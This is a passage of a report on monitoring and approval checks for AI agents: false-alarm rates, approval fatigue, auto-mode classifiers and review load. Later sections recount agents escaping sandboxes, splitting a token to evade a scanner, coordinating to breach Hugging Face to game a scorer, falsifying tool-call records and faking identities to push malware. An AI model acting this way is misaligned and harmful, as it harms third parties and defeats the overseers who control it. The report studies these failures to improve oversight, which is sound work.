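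If an engineer needs five minutes to check a flagged action, checking the step monitor's alarms takes 417 hours, more than two people's work for the month. A flagged session takes longer to check, but at half an hour each, the session monitor's alarms take only about 30 hours. The company could reduce the difference by grouping the step monitor's alarms by session, especially if one unusual job sets off the same rule 40 times. Grouping helps less if the alarms are spread evenly across sessions. If errors were independent, 63 per cent of sessions would contain at least one false alarm.

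Judging whole sessions also delays detection, because a monitor that waits until the end finds the copied credential after the agent has sent it. If the monitor instead judges the trace after every step, it makes 200 judgements per session. To keep false alarms to 1 per cent of sessions, it again needs a false-alarm rate of about one in 20,000 per judgement, unless its errors cluster in a few sessions. Axelsson describes a related "unit of analysis problem", in which testers have to decide how much data a detector may examine before they count an intrusion as missed. An alarm one second after the agent sends the credential might count as a success in a test. It would help the company cancel the credential, but it would come too late to keep it secret.

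All these figures also depend on there being ten harmful sessions. If an attacker caused 1,000 instead, the same step monitor would still raise about 5,000 false alarms but also 900 real ones, so 15 per cent of its alarms would be real. The company can't know the true number of harmful sessions in advance, but it could estimate it by closely examining a random sample. With only ten harmful sessions in 5,000, though, a sample of 100 would usually contain none.

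### When two checks miss the same things

Suppose a reviewing model and an engineer each miss 20 per cent of harmful patches, and either of them can reject a patch. The share that gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(model misses) × P(engineer misses, given that the model missed)

If the model's and the engineer's misses are independent, the share of harmful patches that both miss is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. If the engineer misses half of the patches that the model missed, it is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 per cent. The engineer's overall miss rate can be 20 per cent in both cases, so the company can't find out which case it is in by testing the two separately. It has to test both on the same harmful patches.

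In Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, described earlier, the testers missed 910 dangerous commands and Claude Code's auto mode missed 116. If those misses had been independent, about 100 commands would have got past both, but 110 did. Shared errors therefore made only a small difference. The testers added little mainly because they missed 86 per cent of the commands.

A company can also block something only when both checks flag it. This reduces false alarms but lets more harm through. If two independent checks each miss 20 per cent of harmful cases, together they miss 36 per cent. Auto mode's classifier works this way, blocking an action only if its quick answer and its longer reasoning both flag it.

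Average miss rates also don't show which harms get through. In the hypothetical month, the session monitor misses one harmful session. If the harm is a weakened signature check, the patch gate has a good chance of catching it, but if it is a copied credential, the gate can't catch it. The company gains most from a second check that catches the kinds of harm the existing one misses, even if the second check has a higher average miss rate. The company also has to handle the false alarms from both checks, up to about 150 in this example.

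### Approval fatigue

Claude Code originally asked its user for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic first reported that users approved 93 per cent of these prompts, then raised the figure to 97 per cent in an August 2026 update. Anthropic thinks many people had stopped reading the prompts, a habit known as approval fatigue.

A high approval rate doesn't prove this, because a careful user would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. But other evidence supports Anthropic's explanation. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented, so they did object when they had something substantial to consider. About 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed all permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

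Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with the classifier described earlier. Actions permitted by the user's own narrow rules still skip the classifier. Claude Code suspends very broad rules, such as one that permits every Python command, because they would let dangerous commands skip it too.

If all 1,000,000 actions in the hypothetical month went through this classifier, its false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent would produce about 4,000 false alarms, nearly as many as the step monitor would produce. Most of them would not need a person's time. Anthropic returns each refusal to the agent with a reason and tells it to find a safer way instead of working around the block. A person becomes involved only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, and if nobody is present then, the session ends. Axelsson's argument is largely about the attention of the person who reads the alarms, so it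 matters less when the agent can respond to them itself.

Retries also give an agent more chances to do something harmful. The classifier's measured miss rate for overeager actions is 17 per cent. If each attempt independently had that chance of getting past the classifier, an agent that tried three different ways would succeed at least once 43 per cent of the time. The real figure could be lower because the attempts would probably resemble each other, but Anthropic's miss rates are for single actions, so they don't show whether it is.

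Anthropic also examined sessions from ordinary use in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Using a model to grade harm, it found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so they may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic reports that about 10 per cent of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a refusal. It treats this as a sign that auto mode is useful, but we can't tell without knowing how many of those refusals were correct.

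Anthropic made auto mode the default for several plans in August. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is now the default for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Harder tests of automatic approval

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target or the acceptable risk was not. They examined 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81 per cent of those that went beyond what the user had authorised, partly because 36.8 per cent of all 253 actions were edits to project files, which its classifier never checks. Of the 160 actions it did check, the classifier allowed 70.3 per cent of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9 per cent of the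 authorised ones.

Ji and colleagues point out that their results don't contradict Anthropic's figures, because they deliberately chose ambiguous cases. The test is also from April, before Anthropic improved the classifier. Still, the results show that error rates measured on one kind of work may not hold for another.

Some mistakes happen because a command's text doesn't show what the command will do. For example, `make clean` runs whatever instructions a project's Makefile contains, which could delete only temporary files or the entire source code. Wu, Chen and colleagues (*Shall We Approve?*, 2026) built Caper, which first runs each command in an isolated container with no network access. A model then reads a short report of the files the command changed, the secrets it read and the connections it attempted. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the container to its earlier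 state.

Wu and colleagues tested it on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file, each paired with a harmless task that had the same request and command. Without the report, the approving model let 17.6 per cent of the dangerous tasks end in harm and blocked the command in 61.8 per cent of the harmless ones. With the report, these figures fell to 7.8 and 1.0 per cent. The report reduced both kinds of error by giving the model better information, which a change of threshold would not do.

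In the same test, harm occurred in 62.7 per cent of the dangerous tasks with auto mode, compared with 71.6 per cent with no approval at all. Wu and colleagues used an OpenAI model as auto mode's classifier, so the result doesn't measure the version Anthropic provides. They also didn't test Caper against attackers who adapt to it. A malicious tool could detect the container and do nothing harmful until it was running outside.

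### Review when output doubles

Running a gate also takes people's time, and agents can produce patches faster than a company can add reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, with the help of AI.

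| Measure | Before | April 2026 or latest |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment in the review | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled. The typical reviewer wrote about as many comments as before but approved twice as many pull requests without comment. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that AI tools raised a developer's output to about 1.5 times its earlier level, so the tools may not have caused the whole increase in pull requests.

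Despite the thinner review, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems fair, but these results don't show that reviewers or their automated replacements caught harmful changes.

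A company reverts a change only after somebody notices a problem, and fewer people were reading the code closely. A weakened signature check can go unnoticed for months, and when developers do find a fault, they may fix it with a new patch instead of a revert. Reverting also does nothing about a copied credential, so there is no reason to look for variant A in these figures.

Serious harm may also be too rare to change the revert rate noticeably. Suppose the payment company normally reverts 2 per cent of its patches, or 100 a month. If its gate missed all six visible harms and engineers later reverted every one, the rate would rise to only 2.12 per cent. Ordinary monthly variation would hide that increase. The merge rate is no better as evidence, because it also rises when the gate is more lenient.

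The company in this study paid for unlimited AI tools and strongly encouraged their use, so other companies may see smaller changes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a weaker pattern in open-source AI projects. Humans reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests without detectable AI use, and the rate for those with AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so it may have more to do with which contributors used AI than with how reviewers treated AI-written code.

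### Waiting for a decision or cleaning up afterwards

An automatic check before each command adds little delay. Caper's median approval time was 3.2 seconds. If all 200 actions in a session had to wait that long, the session would take about 11 minutes longer, and nobody would need to be present during the wait.

Human review takes much longer. At the company that He and colleagues studied, one in ten pull requests with a written human review took more than about 73 hours in 2026 from the first commit to the final decision, a figure that had peaked at 114 hours. Some of that time was spent writing the code, but AI-written pull requests also took about 20 per cent longer than others between the first human review and the merge, even after allowing for their size. The overall delay eventually fell because more pull requests skipped close human review, but those that received it remained slow.

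For the date bug, a three-day delay means customers get wrong dates for three more days. That can be expensive, but the company knows about the problem and can move an urgent fix to the front of the queue.

When a monitor only sends an alarm and lets the agent continue, the further damage depends on how soon someone reads the alarm. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 180 more actions if the alarm goes unread for half an hour. If the agent is corrupting payment records, the damage grows with each action, but if it has copied a credential, the main harm happened before the alarm was sent.

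False alarms make this wait longer. One engineer working 160 hours a month can check 1,920 of the step monitor's roughly 5,000 alarms at five minutes each. More than 3,000 are still unchecked at the end of the month, and an engineer who takes them in order won't reach the newest for over six weeks. The engineer could usually check each of the session monitor's 59 alarms the same day.

Wu and colleagues also tested YoloFS, a system that shows the agent what each command changed and lets it undo the changes afterwards. On the tasks with hidden harm, 35.3 per cent of YoloFS runs ended in harm, compared with 7.8 per cent of Caper runs. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 YoloFS runs, and 33 of the 36 runs in which it undid nothing ended in harm. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because YoloFS relies on the agent to notice its own mistake, while Caper uses a separate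 model.

The combined approach described earlier, which holds only the actions the company can't reverse, would avoid most of the delay. If these are 1 per cent of the month's actions, an automatic check at Caper's speed would add about nine hours of waiting across all 5,000 sessions. A person spending two minutes on each action would need 333 hours, and after a few hundred prompts might approve actions without reading the prompts.

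## What caught the problem in recorded cases

Benchmarks measure how often a check works on chosen examples, while recorded incidents show who noticed a real problem, what revealed it and how long that took. People were attacking trusted software releases long before agents could, and incidents involving agents in 2026 went through several of the same channels.

### Attacks by people on software releases

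SolarWinds sells Orion, a program for managing computer networks. In early 2020, attackers planted malware in the company's build system. Whenever the system built Orion, the malware swapped one source file for a malicious version, then put the original back. The source code therefore looked clean, but the finished update contained a backdoor and carried a valid SolarWinds signature. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update.

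One of those customers, the security firm FireEye, discovered the backdoor in December 2020, over eight months after the first malicious update. The first clue was a second phone registered for an employee's login. Investigators traced the intrusion back to Orion and found the malicious code by taking the update apart. The code had been in the update all along, but nobody found it until a suspicious action gave them a reason to look.

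The compression library xz is used in most Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful changes to it for about two years, became a maintainer and, in February 2024, released a version with a backdoor. Part of the malicious code was only in the release package. The rest was in the public repository, disguised as test data. A provenance record might have exposed the first part, but not the second.

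Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, was testing database software when he noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz and reported the backdoor on 29 March, five weeks after the release. By then it had mainly reached test versions of Linux systems.

In March 2026, attackers used stolen credentials to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python library that connects programs to many language models. They uploaded the versions directly to PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, so the source repository had no matching release. The code stole credentials from computers that installed it. A developer noticed because a bug made the code keep starting copies of itself until a computer ran out of memory, and PyPI blocked the package within hours. LiteLLM's maintainers believed the attackers had stolen the publishing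 credentials through a compromised security scanner in the project's build process.

In all three cases, the artefact contained the harmful code, but no review caught it before release. In each case, someone discovered it by noticing the effects of running it, and two of the three discoveries depended on the code being slow or faulty.

### A pull request made against instructions

A different problem arose when OpenAI tested the long-running model for which it later built its trajectory monitor. The test was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and the model found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the model followed the contest's instructions, which were to open a pull request on GitHub. Where earlier models had given up, it spent an hour finding a weakness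 in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to block outside access, and then opened the pull request.

A reviewer who looked only at the pull request would have seen good work. As in variant C, the problem was that nobody had authorised the agent to publish it. The evidence was in the trace, which included both the instruction and the agent's search for a way out.

OpenAI doesn't say how it noticed the pull request, but it closed it quickly. Other contestants had already read it by then, and six successive record entries cite it. One of those came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. The consequences were mild because the agent had published a training method, but if it had published a secret, closing the pull request wouldn't have undone that either.

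The same model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to its task when it split an authentication token to get past a scanner, as described earlier. It had learned what to avoid when the scanner first blocked it. It explained in both its comments to the user and its reasoning trace that it was getting around the scanner, so a monitor that read either one would have had strong evidence even without understanding the code.

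### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, with some of its usual safeguards turned off. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package service OpenAI ran inside its research network. Many of them shared the same credentials for it.

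This service became both a way for the agents to communicate and a way out. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began leaving each other notes in Artifactory in May, using access that OpenAI had given them. They later exploited flaws in the service to reach the internet. OpenAI had several chances to notice before the breach:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.
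- On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged an agent scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found the message board, but the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the run.
- On 5 July, an alarm went off after heavy use by the agents had made Artifactory unavailable. Responders found that agents had gained administrator access. They took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the routes the agents had used.

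OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet on 8 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know how important the message board was. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed and failed to act on several signs. OpenAI's staff saw the message board in May and again in June, so "failed to act" is more accurate for those two signs.

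The agents found working Hugging Face credentials that people had accidentally made public. On 11 July they uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal confidential information, and later that day they were running their own commands on those servers. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

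Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. SecurityBrief UK reports that a combination of signals revealed it, and that the company's detection system uses language models to sort through security records. Hugging Face then had analysis agents go through more than 17,000 recorded events. It cut off the intruding agents' access on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets.

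The next day, still unaware that its agents were responsible, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July it received an alert about unusual account activity, caused by agents attacking OpenAI's own systems in separate runs. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. OpenAI discovered its responsibility when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

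### What the artefacts and traces showed

Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research went to OpenAI to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board in the days up to 13 July and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, so their actions left plenty of evidence.

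Artefacts also contained evidence, but a gate would have had to be in the right place to catch it. In one attempt, agents made Artifactory store a malicious software image under the name of a trusted one. Comparing the image's hash with the original's would have revealed the swap. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had run the image.

In another attempt, agents used a stolen key to open a draft pull request in one of Hugging Face's private repositories. Nobody merged it, but opening it made the project's automated checks run the agents' code, which contacted an outside server. An approval step before the merge was too late to prevent this. A company that tests submitted code automatically has to isolate the tests, because running the code can affect systems outside the test.

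The agents had given this change an innocuous description. When METR used a model to analyse the transcripts, the model's account did not make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. A second model's output suggested that the first might even have overstated the concern, partly because the agent had approval from the message board, but those approvals came from other agents taking part in the attack. METR relied on models for much of its analysis because the transcripts were so long, and it expects that some of the models' errors remain.

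METR also found falsified tool calls in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. The agents had made the record show one command while another ran. METR found only small, obvious tests of this method, with the setup steps still visible, but it couldn't rule out subtler cases. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, though the two may be describing different runs or records. Either way, a company can't assume that a record is accurate if the agent has access to the software that produces it.

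The agents' reasoning traces helped to establish their motive. Hugging Face had inferred from the attack that the agents were trying to cheat, according to its timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). It thought they expected to find the benchmark's solutions on its site. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to make the scorer mark them as passed.

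### Would other monitors have caught it?

OpenAI argues that its normal safeguards would have done better. It ran the automatic reviewer from Codex, its coding agent, on some of the recorded runs and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. It also claims that the reasoning monitor it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

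Both claims are plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI ran these tests after it knew what to look for, and it doesn't report how many false alarms the monitors would have raised on harmless runs. A day's warning would have helped only if someone had stopped the agents, and on 27 June people received an alert, correctly identified its source and let the run continue.

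OpenAI has changed its procedure to address this. Teams that receive a serious alert are now expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule may matter more than the monitor's accuracy because it determines what happens when people are unsure, though it will also stop some harmless work.

The monitors also have to cover the right agents. OpenAI had been reading the reasoning of its internal coding agents for some time but had paid less attention to training and evaluation runs. It now aims to monitor every run in which a model can use tools.

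### A maintainer and a network alarm

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident later in July, while testing seven models on simulated networks. Safety filters were off, and internet access was left on so that agents could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

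In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project through a pull request. It researched the maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press for approval. A maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that when a GitHub user publicly identified the malware, the agent rewrote the code's history, claimed it had included the malicious part by accident and arranged more fake endorsements, timed to look like independent opinions.

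This is the clearest case of an artefact check working before the harm took effect. The maintainer didn't need to know that an agent had written the code, or why it had. But a project that treats comments from several accounts as independent reviews would have been easier to fool. Approval from two authorised people is a stronger safeguard than support from any number of strangers, provided the agent can't control either authorised account.

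AISI found out separately on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. Staff found the pull request, and within an hour of the alert they had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. They then reviewed all 122 runs, which contained more than 212,000 messages.

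The response was fast, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The alarm detected the agent's unusual route to the internet, not the deception, so an agent that opened the same pull request over an ordinary connection might not have triggered it. AISI acknowledges that it had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and is now adding one.

The incident also shows how hard it can be to separate one run from another. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same task, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the instructions and used the accounts. A monitor that judged each run by itself would have missed where the accounts came from.

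### Anthropic's search through old transcripts

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, Anthropic searched the records of its own cyber evaluations. It reviewed more than 141,000 runs, according to Chan's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) discloses that Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

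While pursuing a fictional target, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. According to AI Incident Database's *Claude Mythos 5*, the package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, which had presumably run the package to see what it did. The package stole credentials from the scanner, and Mythos 5 used them to get further into the company's systems. Running software to examine it is reasonable only where there are no useful credentials to steal. The member of the public who opened AISI's malicious code did so more safely, in isolation.

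The registry's automated defences removed the package, so an artefact check worked, but too late for those 15 systems. Removing the package didn't stop the agent from using what it had already stolen. Nobody connected the package with Anthropic's test until the company reviewed its transcripts. According to Fortune (2026), none of the three organisations had detected the intrusions before Anthropic told them or, in one case, tried to tell them.

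In another of the incidents, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped on its own after concluding that the system was not part of the exercise. No gate or monitor intervened. Anthropic considers the incidents more an operational failure than an alignment failure.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Trusted channel | Evidence in an artefact | Evidence in actions | Who noticed | How long it took |
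|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Signed software update | Backdoor in the update, but not in the stored source code | Unexpected phone registration | A customer | Over eight months |
| xz, 2024 | Maintainer's release | Hidden code in the package and test data | Slow logins | A user | Five weeks |
| LiteLLM, 2026 | Project's registry account | Code that stole credentials | Computer ran out of memory | A user | Hours |
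| OpenAI's pull request | Public pull request | None, because the work was sound | Search for a way out of the sandbox | OpenAI, by unstated means | Not stated, but after others had read it |
| OpenAI's split token | Model's existing access to its working environment | No whole token for the scanner to find | The full sequence and the model's own comments | OpenAI, by unstated means | Not stated |
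| Hugging Face breach | Package service and exposed user credentials | Malicious dataset and a falsely named image | Network scans, messages and unusual account activity | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | About two days for Hugging Face, nine for OpenAI |
| AISI's test | GitHub accounts and pull requests | Malware in the proposed code | Fake identities and traffic through Tor | A maintainer and a GitHub user, and separately AISI | Up to three days for AISI |
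| Anthropic's package | Public package registry | Malicious package | Use of stolen credentials | The registry, then Anthropic | About an hour for the registry, and a later review for Anthropic |

In most of these cases, someone outside the organisation responsible for the software or the agent noticed the problem first. These were customers, users, a maintainer, a registry and the victim of an attack. If the payment company's agent published a bad release, a customer might therefore be the first to notice, so the company would need a way for customers to report problems and someone able to withdraw the release.

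Most of the alarms inside organisations came from side effects, such as an overloaded service, a network scan or traffic through Tor. A general monitor can detect these without information about the agent's task. None of those monitors checked whether the agent was doing what somebody had asked for, so an agent with fewer noticeable side effects could have broken the same rules for longer.

### The cases nobody detected

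These cases can't show how often each kind of check works, because an incident usually enters the record only after someone detects it. Suppose the record contains 80 incidents, 60 caught by gates and 20 by monitors. There could have been 100 harmful artefacts and 100 harmful actions, with gates catching 60 per cent of the artefacts and monitors 20 per cent of the actions. The record would look the same if there had been 75 harmful artefacts and 400 harmful actions, with gates catching 80 per cent and monitors 5 per cent.

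Anthropic searched more than 141,000 runs for incidents that nobody had reported and found three, none of which the victims had noticed. This suggests that other organisations may have undetected incidents too. Anthropic's search could also have missed some. AISI has begun a similar search of about 40,000 past samples. Incidents can also take months to come to light. OpenAI learned only in August that an agent had accessed a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, in June.

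The rates differ greatly between tests. AISI found unsanctioned actions in about 8 per cent of all runs and in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. The 43 runs were not independent, since some agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind. We also can't apply these rates to ordinary office work.

One reason is that the tasks encouraged agents to look for other routes. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. AISI had misconfigured some of its prompts, so agents wrongly believed they had to go beyond the task to solve it. But some agents went beyond the task even when they had the instructions they needed.

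The missing safeguards also matter, because OpenAI found in preliminary tests that its normal product settings could reduce its agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. But even a small rate can produce incidents when a company runs millions of sessions. The cases still show what evidence such behaviour leaves, which depends less on why the agent misbehaved.

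Much of the evidence comes from the companies whose agents caused the problem. METR's investigation is more independent because METR took no payment and could read unredacted transcripts. But OpenAI set the dates and could redact private information from the published report, and METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response to the warnings. According to The Decoder, METR wants broader investigations that would also examine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the company's remedies address it.

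### Fixing symptoms or learning from deployment

Some critics say OpenAI's July account of its long-running model describes treating symptoms. OpenAI added a monitor and restored access, but they think a model that searches for ways around its restrictions is still misaligned, even if the monitor catches it. They expect such a model to find new gaps as it becomes more capable, especially if it can keep trying and see which attempts fail.

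OpenAI also trained this model to remember instructions better, after finding that its models got worse at this during long runs. The critics doubt that forgetting explains why a model would break out of a sandbox, and the pull request partly supports them. The model had two conflicting instructions about where to post its results, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that its hour-long search for a vulnerability depended on forgetting anything.

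OpenAI argues for limited, monitored deployment on the grounds that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. Its existing tests had missed these problems, but internal use revealed them while few people had access. OpenAI could then pause the model, turn the failures into new tests and restore access gradually. If it had relied only on pre-release tests, it might have given the model to many more people before finding the problems.

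This is a good argument for starting small, but it holds only if limited access limits the possible harm and the company acts on what it sees. Neither condition was met before the Hugging Face breach. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff had access to the research model that drove the attack, yet its agents reached another company's servers. After OpenAI repaired Artifactory in early July, the agents found another way out within two days.
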